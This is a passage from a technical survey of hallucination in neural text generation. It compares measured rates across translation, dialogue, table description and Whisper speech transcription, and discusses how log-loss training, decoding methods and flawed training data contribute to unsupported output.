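One test of translation models made small changes to the source, such as a misspelling, and checked whether a good translation became nearly worthless. This was rare for all models. For low-resource languages, the average rate was 0.06% for ChatGPT and 0.30% for the large M2M-100. For mid-resource languages, it was 0.18% for ChatGPT and 0.02% for M2M-100. ChatGPT's failures included output in the wrong language, text that ran on too long, and an answer that there was "no way to translate" an English sentence into Vietnamese.

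In the other test, ChatGPT translated sentences on which an M2M-100 model had hallucinated. Its translations were better on average for low-resource languages and almost never oscillated. But NLLB, a dedicated translation model from a different family, generally did better still on low- and mid-resource languages. The improvement therefore doesn't require a chat model, and a model with different training data may be enough. Detached translations were hard to correct with another M2M-100 model trained on the same data as the original.

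### Hallucinated tokens in Chinese-English translation

Zhou and colleagues counted hallucinated tokens, using the broader definition that includes wrong names, and chose material that was likely to cause errors. They trained two models on millions of Chinese-English sentence pairs from law, news and subtitles, but only 870 from patents. The models translated 150 sentences from patents and 100 about COVID-19. Three bilingual annotators marked unsupported tokens, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it.

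mBART, a multilingual version of BART, hallucinated 11.1% of its tokens. A Transformer without pretraining hallucinated 18.1%. Pretraining is not the only difference between the two, because mBART has twelve layers in each half and the Transformer has six.

Agreement between annotators (Fleiss's kappa) was about 0.56 for tokens and 0.67 for whole sentences, lower than the 0.8 for XSum summaries. Zhou and colleagues say this is likely because it can be hard to tell an ungrammatical translation from a hallucinated one, and because the annotators sometimes struggled to understand the patents.

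These rates are consistent with the much lower ones for German-English, because a sentence with one wrong name adds to the token rate but isn't detached from its source, and because the German-English model was translating familiar kinds of text.

### Dialogue

Some chatbots receive a passage of text on which to base each reply. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) tested three such systems on three datasets. The systems were GPT-2, a decoder-only model; DoHA, which is based on BART and attends separately to the passage and the conversation; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added control tokens that steer it towards objective replies supported by the passage. For each system and dataset, two linguists judged 200 randomly chosen test replies. The table gives the share of replies with any hallucination and, in brackets, the share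 that was entirely hallucinated.

| Model | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.2% (66.0%) | 81.5% (75.5%) | 79.0% (70.5%) |
| DoHA | 68.5% (39.6%) | 72.5% (62.5%) | 78.0% (53.0%) |
| CTRL | 36.0% (31.0%) | 67.0% (62.5%) | 65.2% (48.5%) |

These rates are among the highest for any task, but they don't measure how often the models said something false. The linguists also counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences that weren't in the passage, and these made up most of GPT-2's and DoHA's hallucinations. People add such things in conversation too, and 62% to 67% of the human-written replies in the same comparison contained a hallucination. An invented opinion is harmless in small talk, unlike an invented date, which could mislead someone.

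DoHA's rate was higher on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, whose passages average 215 and 300 words, than on Wizard of Wikipedia, whose passages average only 27. Short passages support fewer statements, but they don't seem to explain the high rates. Nucleus sampling may have contributed. The systems used this method, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 60%. Dziri and colleagues suspect that this makes hallucination more likely, but they did not test it.

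A system can score well on faithfulness without being useful to talk to. CTRL had a low hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists labelled 42% of its replies there as supported yet uncooperative, meaning that they did not fit the conversation. Most of these replies copied large parts or all of the passage.

### Table description

In table description, a model writes a sentence about a set of table cells. *ToTTo* (2020) introduced a dataset of more than 120,000 training examples from Wikipedia tables. Annotators highlighted the relevant cells, about three or four per table, and revised an existing sentence until the table supported it. A check found that 93.6% of the reference sentences were faithful.

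The human evaluation covered 500 random outputs from each of two versions of BERT-to-BERT, which has the same design as the summarizer BertS2S. The versions differ in the text used to pretrain BERT. One version's outputs were faithful 76.2% of the time and the other's 73.6%, so about a quarter contained unsupported content. Typical additions were plausible words such as "first" and "winning". One version was faithful for 81.1% of tables that resembled those in the training data, but only 66.6% of the others.

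T5 made factual errors less often in a later study. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of T5 on ToTTo and annotated 754 outputs about politics from each. T5-base made factual errors in 124 outputs, or 16.4% (given as 17% in the paper), and T5-large in 86, or 11.4%. A further 36% of T5-base outputs and 29% of T5-large outputs left out information but stated nothing false. Annotator agreement was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.62.

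Most of the error types in this study, such as wrong names and numbers, correspond to intrinsic hallucination. For example, T5-base wrote that voters had approved a Minnesota amendment with 53.84% of the vote, when 53.84% had voted against it. Once the researchers included the relevant cells in the input, the model correctly wrote that the amendment was defeated.

Many ToTTo tables had similar problems, including several values in one cell and unclear column headings. Correcting the inputs of 210 samples reduced factual errors by 62% for T5-base and 57% for T5-large. Much of the error rate on ToTTo therefore depends on how the dataset presents its tables. The model still contributes, because it fills in missing or unclear values with definite claims.

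### Speech transcription

OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages, paired with transcripts, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). Unlike BART, Whisper was not first trained to rebuild damaged text, so learning to fill gaps cannot be the cause of its hallucinations.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings twice in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers checked a pair of transcripts by hand if the two differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said.

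They found that 187 recordings, or 1.4%, had invented phrases or sentences in the transcript from at least one run. The paper calls this figure a share of transcriptions, but it is a share of recordings. The share of transcripts is 1.2%, or 312 out of 26,280. Both figures are probably too low, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, and the researchers did not count text in other languages.

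The invented text usually followed an accurate transcript of what the person had said. After a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. Of the hallucinated transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and 8% contained false authority, such as website links or thanks to viewers.

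Speakers with aphasia had a higher rate than the control group, 1.7% against 1.2%. They also pause more: on average, 41% of their recordings contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses explain only part of the difference. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for the non-vocal share was 0.951, so a recording with 26 points more silence or noise, the difference between the two groups, has

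$$e^{0.951 \times 0.26} \approx 1.28$$

times the odds of a hallucination. The length of the speech had a larger effect, with ten additional words multiplying the odds by about 1.75.

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper hallucinated on only 12. It had hallucinated on 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs, so chance can't explain the drop, which the researchers attribute to an update of Whisper in late November. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no hallucinations on the same recordings, but the comparison favoured them because the recordings had been chosen for Whisper's failures.

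A follow-up by the same team, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem. The researchers ran 6,185 longer recordings from the same collection through all six services. They confirmed hallucinations by Whisper in 56 recordings, at least 0.9% of the total, and none by the other services. All but three involved speakers with aphasia. Aphasia multiplied the odds of hallucination by about 4.5, even after the researchers controlled for pauses, background noise and other factors.

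The transcripts date from October 2023, before the update, so the study does not show how often the current service hallucinates. That rate matters in medicine, where a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits, according to an Associated Press report cited by Mei and colleagues.

### Recordings without speech

More recent measurements mostly use recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript is then empty, so any text counts as a hallucination. This makes hallucinations easy to count but produces much higher rates.

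Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 clips of noises, animal sounds and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited a subtitling community. Such phrases are common at the end of online videos, and Barański and colleagues conclude that Whisper learned them from video transcripts.

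Whisper can also repeat a phrase again and again. Researchers call this looping, and it is the counterpart of an oscillatory translation. Looping occurred in 9% of the hallucinations on clips without speech, but in most of those detected in speech with added noise.

For that experiment they took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, each about 10 seconds long, and added noise before the speech, after it, or both. They also cut or extended 200 clips without speech to fixed lengths.

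| Length of noise | Noise alone | Noise added to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

The last column counts only looping and phrases from a list of common hallucinations, so it may miss others. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, and Barański and colleagues found that the rate rose noticeably for files longer than that. Silence caused nearly as many hallucinations as noise (17.1% against 21.1% across all lengths). These results support the link between pauses and hallucinations in the interview studies, because here the researchers added the gap themselves and kept the speech the same.

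The rate depends heavily on the choice of clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report a rate of 86.9% for the same large-v3 model on their own set of non-speech clips. The small version of Whisper had a lower rate of 72.6%.

Whisper's errors may also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

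### Which rates can be compared

| Task | Model | Unit | Rate | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English translation | Transformer | sentence | 8.6% | worst-scored outputs, so not a prevalence |
| Translation, low-resource languages | M2M-100, large | sentence | 11.2% mean, 2.2% median | Wikipedia text, automatic detectors |
| Chinese-English translation | mBART | token | 11.1% | 250 sentences from unfamiliar domains |
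| Chinese-English translation | Transformer | token | 18.1% | the same 250 sentences |
| Dialogue | DoHA (BART) | reply | 68.5% to 78.0% | 200 random replies per dataset |
| Dialogue | GPT-2 | reply | 79.0% to 81.5% | 200 random replies per dataset |
| Table description | BERT-to-BERT | sentence | 23.8% to 26.4% | 500 random outputs per version |
| Table description | T5-base | output | 16.4% | 754 outputs about politics |
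| Table description | T5-large | output | 11.4% | 754 outputs about politics |
| Transcription of interviews | Whisper, 2023 | recording | 1.4% | 13,140 short recordings |
| Transcription of interviews | Whisper, 2023 | recording | at least 0.9% | 6,185 longer recordings |
| Audio without speech | Whisper large-v3 | clip | 40.3% | 301,317 clips |
| Audio without speech | Whisper large-v3 | clip | 86.9% | a different set of clips |

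The safest comparisons are between models in the same study: mBART with the Transformer, DoHA with GPT-2, and T5-base with T5-large. The two interview studies of Whisper also used fairly similar methods, although their recordings differ in length.

Zhou and colleagues' token rates for Chinese-English translation and XSum summarization can be compared because they used the same unit and the same majority rule for both. A standard Transformer hallucinated 18.1% of its tokens in translation and 46.7% in summarization. The translation rate was much lower even though the translation test used unfamiliar material.

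BertS2S and BERT-to-BERT share a design, which allows a rougher comparison. Hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of the XSum summaries from BertS2S and about a quarter of the table descriptions from BERT-to-BERT. The annotation rules differed, and *ToTTo*'s were more lenient in one respect, because annotators accepted a fact that was in a reference even if it was not in the table. But the references differ even more than the outputs, with hallucinations in 76.9% of XSum references and 6.4% of ToTTo references, so the training data is a likely cause of much of the gap.

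## What the training objective and decoding predict

Models trained on references full of unsupported details tend to write such details themselves. The usual training objective, known as *log-loss*, predicts this. Fine-tuning minimizes the negative log-probability of the references. For a source $x$, the average over all the references that people might write is

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x) = H(p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p)$$

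where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the references and $p$ is the model's distribution. The entropy $H$ does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far the model is from the references, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each output the probability with which people write it, whether or not the source supports it.

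Suppose that 60% of the references for a certain kind of article add a year that the article lacks. If the model adds a year with probability $q$, its average loss on this choice is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. A nearly faithful model with $q = 0.01$ has a loss of 2.77, and a completely faithful one has an infinite loss.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. For example, one headline about a new Microsoft system included "Thursday", which was not in the source. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others, so the 35% accounted for about 47% of the total loss.

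Kang and Hashimoto favour total variation distance, a bounded measure that limits the influence of rare bad references. But it would not remove a fault that is common in the references. In the year example, the distance is $|0.6 - q|$, which is also lowest at $q = 0.6$.

### How decoding changes the rate

If 60% of the references add a year, sampling from the best model adds one 60% of the time. Greedy decoding adds one every time, because adding a year is the more probable choice. If only 40% of the references add a year, sampling adds one 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. Greedy decoding can therefore make a fault more or less frequent in the output than it is in the references.

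Nucleus sampling falls between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) notes that a small threshold makes it equivalent to greedy decoding, while a large one allows more variety. A threshold of 60% would make it behave exactly like greedy decoding in both versions of the example, and a threshold of 90% would make it behave like ordinary sampling.

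Beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole outputs, can leave the year out even when the model assigns a 60% probability to including one. If that 60% is divided evenly between two years, each output with a year has a probability of 30%, while the output without one has a probability of 40%.

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) ran a close equivalent of the year example in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. They chose ten words, replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes at a known rate, and trained a new translation model. Sampling closely reproduced every rate. Beam search used a substitute too often when its rate was above 50% and too rarely when it was 50% or less.

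Beam search can also amplify a fault that affects only a few reference translations. In two translation datasets, Ott and colleagues found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the references were mostly copies of the source sentence. On English-French, copies made up 2.6% of the outputs with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The first copied word had a low probability, but after about three words the rest of the copy was almost certain. A wide beam keeps the unlikely beginning long enough for the copy to end up with the highest score.

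Even a model that fits the data perfectly can give its highest probability to a copy of the source. If 2% of the references are copies and the other 98% are spread evenly over 100 different translations, each translation has a probability of only 0.98%, so the copy is the most probable output.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many outputs and chooses the one most similar to the rest, also reduces the problem. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), about 10% of the training examples were copies. Around 50% of beam search's outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

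Copies add no unsupported information, so they are not hallucinations. But the same effect could favour any sentence that many references repeat word for word, such as the "series of letters" phrase BART learned from XSum.

### The language prior and the source

The log-probability of a token splits into two parts:

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

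The first part is the *language prior*, which reflects how likely the token is given only the preceding words. The second is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between the source and the token, which is positive if the source makes the token more likely and negative if the source makes it less likely.

A strong prior can outweigh the source. Suppose an article reports a trial in Mold, a small town in Wales, and the summary so far reads "A man has been jailed at a court in". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

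| Next token | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Log prior | PMI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cardiff" | 0.30 | 0.36 | −1.20 | 0.18 | −1.02 |
| "Mold" | 0.01 | 0.25 | −4.61 | 3.22 | −1.39 |

The source makes "Mold" 25 times as likely and "Cardiff" only 1.2 times as likely, yet greedy decoding writes "Cardiff".

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed a decoding method that reduces the weight of the prior. It scores each token by

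$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \lambda \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

and takes the second probability from a separate language model that does not see the source. This score equals $(1-\lambda)$ times the log prior plus the full PMI. In the example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.11 puts "Mold" first.

The method applies the correction only when the model is uncertain, that is, when the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. In human-annotated XSum references, entropy was higher on average at the start of an unsupported span than at supported tokens. Restricting the correction also limits damage to the wording, because PMI on its own favours rare words. For example, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand given the source has a PMI of 4.61, higher than that of "Mold". Using PMI at every step lowered ROUGE-L by about 3%, compared with 1% for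 the restricted version.

The benefit for BART was very small. ROUGE-L did not change, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first score more because its detector was trained on XSum, but they had no human judgements of the new summaries. They also chose $\lambda$ and the threshold on the same 500 references they used to measure the effect on known hallucinated tokens, which favours the method.

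In the sample article, a drunk driver killed one man on a motorbike. With the correction, a Transformer without pretraining wrote that the crash had "killed a couple", an error its original summary did not contain. BART's summary changed from "a man" to "a drink-driver", which the article supports.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures association, so a word can score highly even if the source doesn't support it. An article about UKIP would raise the probability of "Farage" even if it never mentioned him. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) address this by comparing a token's probability given the source with its probability given only the source's topic. They report better faithfulness on XSum.

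A related method, context-aware decoding, compares one model's outputs with and without the source. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that it made summaries by several models, including FLAN-T5, more faithful. The method gives PMI a weight of $1+\alpha$ and the prior a weight of one. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) reports that Shi and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ for summarization. This setting ranks tokens in the same order as $\lambda = 0.33$.

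Papers on newer decoder-only models still use both methods as baselines. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the best $\lambda$ was between 0.05 and 0.20 for Llama-2 and Mistral across seven datasets. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) compares its method with context-aware decoding and with a version that adjusts the correction based on how much the two distributions differ.

### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

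According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pretraining with log-loss produces false statements even if every training text is true. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. The test data are half valid responses and half random errors, and the classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

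$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's sampled responses that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on "is it valid?". $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and wrong responses to a prompt $c$, and the threshold is one divided by the size of the smallest $E_c$. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and their share of the training data. Log-loss keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

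A birthday that never appears in the training data illustrates the bound. A model that has to name a date can only give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, and is wrong on half of the test data. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong at about the same rate.

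For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the error rate, which is the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that these errors survive later training because most benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only help. They had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions and withhold an answer if two attempts disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell from 49% to 42%, so scoring by accuracy alone would favor the version that made more errors.

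### When the answer is in the source

The inequality applies to any prompt, so $c$ can be an article and the response a summary. An earlier version of the theory, from 2024, had no prompts. It defined a fact as any statement that can occur in the training documents (*Innovation*, 2026). Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, regardless of whether the statement is faithful to a particular article.

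If "valid" means faithful, the assumption of valid training data fails for the summarization dataset XSum, where most references contain a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues class bad training data as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not treat it formally. The simpler log-loss argument also applies when the training data contains hallucinations.

If "valid" means true, the assumption is more plausible, because the details BBC journalists add are usually correct. The theory then applies to whether a model's additions are true. A first name that the model saw only once in training is the same kind of fact as a rarely mentioned birthday. This may partly explain why about half of the entities BART added to its summaries were false.

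The step about facts without a pattern does not apply to details that the source gives. A model can copy a name it has never seen, and one general rule, to write only what the source supports, separates valid summaries from invalid ones. The classifier's error rate could therefore in principle approach zero, and the bound would then not require any hallucinations.

A model can still make errors if it cannot apply that rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without seeing the first word, so it is wrong at least half the time. A summarizer has the same problem when the relevant passage is beyond its input limit.

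The bound has two more limits. It applies to sampled outputs, whereas most summarizers use beam search, which can suppress less common errors. It is also weak unless wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. They do for questions about birthdays, but an article has a great many valid summaries, and the formula compares the largest set of valid responses with the smallest set of wrong ones, even if the two sets belong to different articles.

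The argument about incentives also applies to summarization, but less strongly. A summarizer can leave out a doubtful detail instead of writing "I don't know", but including the detail can raise its ROUGE score. Adding one word to a summary with a ROUGE-1 score of $F$ raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching the reference is greater than $F/2$. At BART's average of 45.1% on XSum, this threshold is about 23%, so adding a year that is probably not in the reference can still raise the expected score.

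### What theory cannot settle

Theory does not predict how much each factor contributes in a real model. A model that fitted the XSum references perfectly and sampled its outputs would hallucinate at the same rates as the references. In human annotations, the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested came fairly close to this for extrinsic hallucinations, but their intrinsic rates were more than twice that of the references. An imperfect fit, the decoding method or both must account for the excess, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

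Real models depart from the distribution of their references. Ott and colleagues found that two translations sampled from their English-French model resembled each other much less than two human translations did, with an average overlap score (BLEU) of 28.6 against 44.5. The model spread its probability over too many sentences. Log-loss theory describes the best possible model and does not quantify how far a particular trained model falls short of it.

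Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference, but note that biased or incomplete data can combine with unstable decoding to make errors worse. A wrong year in a summary might come from reference summaries that often add years, a strong language prior, a failure to use the article, or beam search. It might also come from exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human-written text and continuing the model's own output. The sentence looks the same in each case, so separating these causes requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

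## Experiments on training data and training method

*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examined summarizers at several points during fine-tuning to find out what they learn from their reference summaries. The study used BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a collection of media interviews. It saved ten versions of each model, nine during training and one at the end, and had each version summarize the same 800 texts per dataset.

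### Copying early, hallucinating late

Early in training, every model copied much of its wording from the article. On XSum, BART rewrote about as much as the references do after 10% of its training, and PEGASUS after about 30%. BART's ROUGE-1 score kept rising after that, from 41.9 to 44.7. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, neither model ever rewrote as much as the references. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the many references in those datasets that largely copy the source. BART gave these references much higher probabilities than those with little copying, so it usually copied wording when it wrote a summary.

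On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, the rate of factual errors followed the amount of rewriting, rather than falling with training as the researchers had expected. For example, BART's copying on CNN/DailyMail dropped suddenly about 30% of the way through training, and errors rose at the same point. But rewriting can't be the whole explanation, because on XSum it levelled off early while errors kept gradually increasing.

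The XSum references are a likely cause of that increase. One of them describes a bomb hoax at offices used by a Belfast politician and includes the word "Party", which the article does not support. BART soon gave a high probability to "package", which is in the article, but learned "Party" later and with less confidence. Throughout training, BART generally gave hallucinated reference words lower probabilities than supported ones.

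An automatic detector, rather than people, counted the errors in this study. If the detector wrongly flags some paraphrases as errors, the results overstate the link between rewriting and error. That would not explain the later rise in errors on XSum, where the amount of rewriting hardly changed.

Decoder-only models show a similar order when they learn facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models may learn fine-tuning examples with new knowledge more slowly than examples that fit what they already know. Once they have learned the new examples, they may hallucinate more about facts they knew before.

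### Loss truncation

If hallucinated words tend to have a high loss, training can avoid many of them by ignoring high-loss words. Kang and Hashimoto had proposed a version of this method, *loss truncation*, that drops whole examples. Goyal and colleagues applied it to single tokens, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, so that it learned the more predictable words.
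2. They then computed the loss of each reference token and compared it with a threshold $q$, the median loss of the last 10,000 tokens.
3. For another 5,000 steps, they ignored every token above the threshold and trained on the rest.

The loss in the third step is

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the token's loss is below $q$ and 0 otherwise. The ignored words stay in the prefix, so the model still reads them but no longer learns to write them.

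In one reference, "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" has signed a new contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The article does not give his first name, and the method correctly ignored "Jack", as well as "Championship" and "until 2018". It also ignored "flank" but kept "er", the second piece of "flanker", because "er" is easy to predict after "flank".

The error rate fell after truncation began, while ROUGE and the amount of rewriting stayed about the same. Dropping whole summaries did not reduce errors. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because three or four wrong words in a twenty-word summary raise its average loss too little for the summary to be dropped.

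Because the references and the model stayed the same, the result supports the view that unsupported reference words cause some of the errors. However, the method is imprecise. It ignores about ten of every twenty words, so if only three or four are unsupported, it also ignores at least six supported ones. It may therefore work partly by discouraging unusual words in general. The evidence again comes from the automatic detector.

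Zhou and colleagues used their hallucination detector to choose which tokens to ignore during training. They tested this in *self-training*, where a teacher model translates new sentences and a student model is trained on the translations. Their teacher's training data included only 870 pairs of patent sentences, and it made many mistakes when translating 2.9 million Chinese patent sentences. The table gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the share of tokens that the detector labelled as hallucinated.

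| Training | BLEU | Predicted hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 16.14 | 13.7% |
| Self-training | 19.31 | 10.0% |
| Self-training with random noise in the source | 19.97 | 12.6% |
| Self-training, ignoring whole high-loss sentences | 19.91 | 8.3% |
| Self-training, ignoring suspect tokens | 20.32 | 6.4% |

The same detector chose the tokens and scored the results, so the student may partly have learned to avoid whatever the detector flags. The higher BLEU score is independent evidence of better translations, but not necessarily of fewer hallucinations. Random noise in the source also raised BLEU, but it increased the predicted hallucination rate.

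Ignoring the loss on suspect words in the training translations worked better than deleting those words, probably because deletion left too many ungrammatical sentences. Dropping whole sentences also helped here, unlike on XSum, perhaps because some of the teacher's translations were wrong throughout.

### An audit of dialogue data

The human-written replies used to train chatbots also contain many hallucinations. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists check 200 training replies from each of three datasets against the passages the replies were supposed to draw on. The linguists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia. They found hallucinations in more than 60% of the replies from each dataset. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences made up 51% to 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset.

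The systems trained on these datasets often hallucinated even more. The first row below gives the rate in the human replies, and the others give each system's difference from it in percentage points.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | +19.2 | +15.0 | +15.1 |
| DoHA (BART) | +6.5 | +6.0 | +14.1 |
| CTRL | −26.0 | +0.5 | +1.3 |

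Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their data. But with 200 replies per group, a difference of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore clear for GPT-2 on all three datasets, but clear for DoHA only on TopicalChat.

DoHA's result on Wizard of Wikipedia is even less certain because four crowdworkers found hallucinations in 74.4% of a larger sample of 4,000 training replies, which is higher than DoHA's own rate of 68.5%. However, 39.6% of DoHA's replies had no supported content at all, twice the 19.7% in the linguists' sample.

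Amplification alone doesn't show that the training method is responsible, because decoding can also make a common fault more frequent. Dziri and colleagues suggested exposure bias, the log-loss objective, sampling and pretraining as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

The training method can greatly affect how often a model hallucinates, even when the training data are the same. CTRL, which adds control tokens to GPT-2, learned from the same conversations as GPT-2. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL's hallucination rate was 45 points lower, although many of its replies merely copied the passage.

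### Planted errors in translation data

Adding known errors to a dataset gives more direct evidence of what bad training data does. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added about 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences to 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, making up roughly 12% of the new training set. To compare four patterns of noise, they trained a separate model on each and checked the translations of 21 sentences by hand.

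| Planted pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 hallucinated | 0 of 21 |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7, all detached | 3, all detached |
| 21 wrong translations, each paired with 1,000 sources | 9, of which 8 copied a training translation | 2, both copied |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 wrong translations | 16 oscillatory | 10 oscillatory |
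| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | all 21 planted translations reproduced | all 21 reproduced |

The type of noise determined the type of hallucination. When the same wrong translation was paired with many different source sentences, the model also produced it for sources it had never seen. It translated one German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a sentence about a football player who "had never experienced a victory like this". When one source had many different translations, the model could not predict any of them and repeated itself. One output used the phrase "has been in the past" twice in a single sentence.

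BLEU scores on the standard German-English test set would not have revealed the problem, because they were 33.7 without planted noise and between 33.3 and 34.0 with it.

Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the cause is clearer here than in studies of existing datasets. But the model had only 42 million parameters and no pretraining, and 21 test sentences are too few to give precise rates. The planted translations were also unrelated to their sources, whereas XSum references are mostly on topic and add only a few unsupported details. The experiment therefore explains detached and oscillatory translations better than it explains a wrong first name in a summary.

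Hallucinations can spread when one model's output becomes another's training data. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the original training sentences, as if to create training data for a student model. An automatic method flagged 41 suspect translations in the original data, 120 in the output of the model trained without added noise, and 688 in the output of the model trained on repeated wrong translations. The method missed many oscillatory translations, so it provides little evidence about how those spread.

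Correct training data can also make a model fragile. The researchers trained ten models on random parts of the corpus and looked for sentences that a model translated much better if it had trained on them, a sign of memorization. They then tried putting each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorized sentences. At least one of the words caused a hallucination for 51 of these sentences, compared with only 1 of 100 randomly chosen sentences. With a stricter measure of memorization, based on exact matches, the counts were much closer, at 8 and 4. Memorization may not be the cause, because many of the memorized sentences were unusual, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam".

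### Exposure bias and minimum risk training

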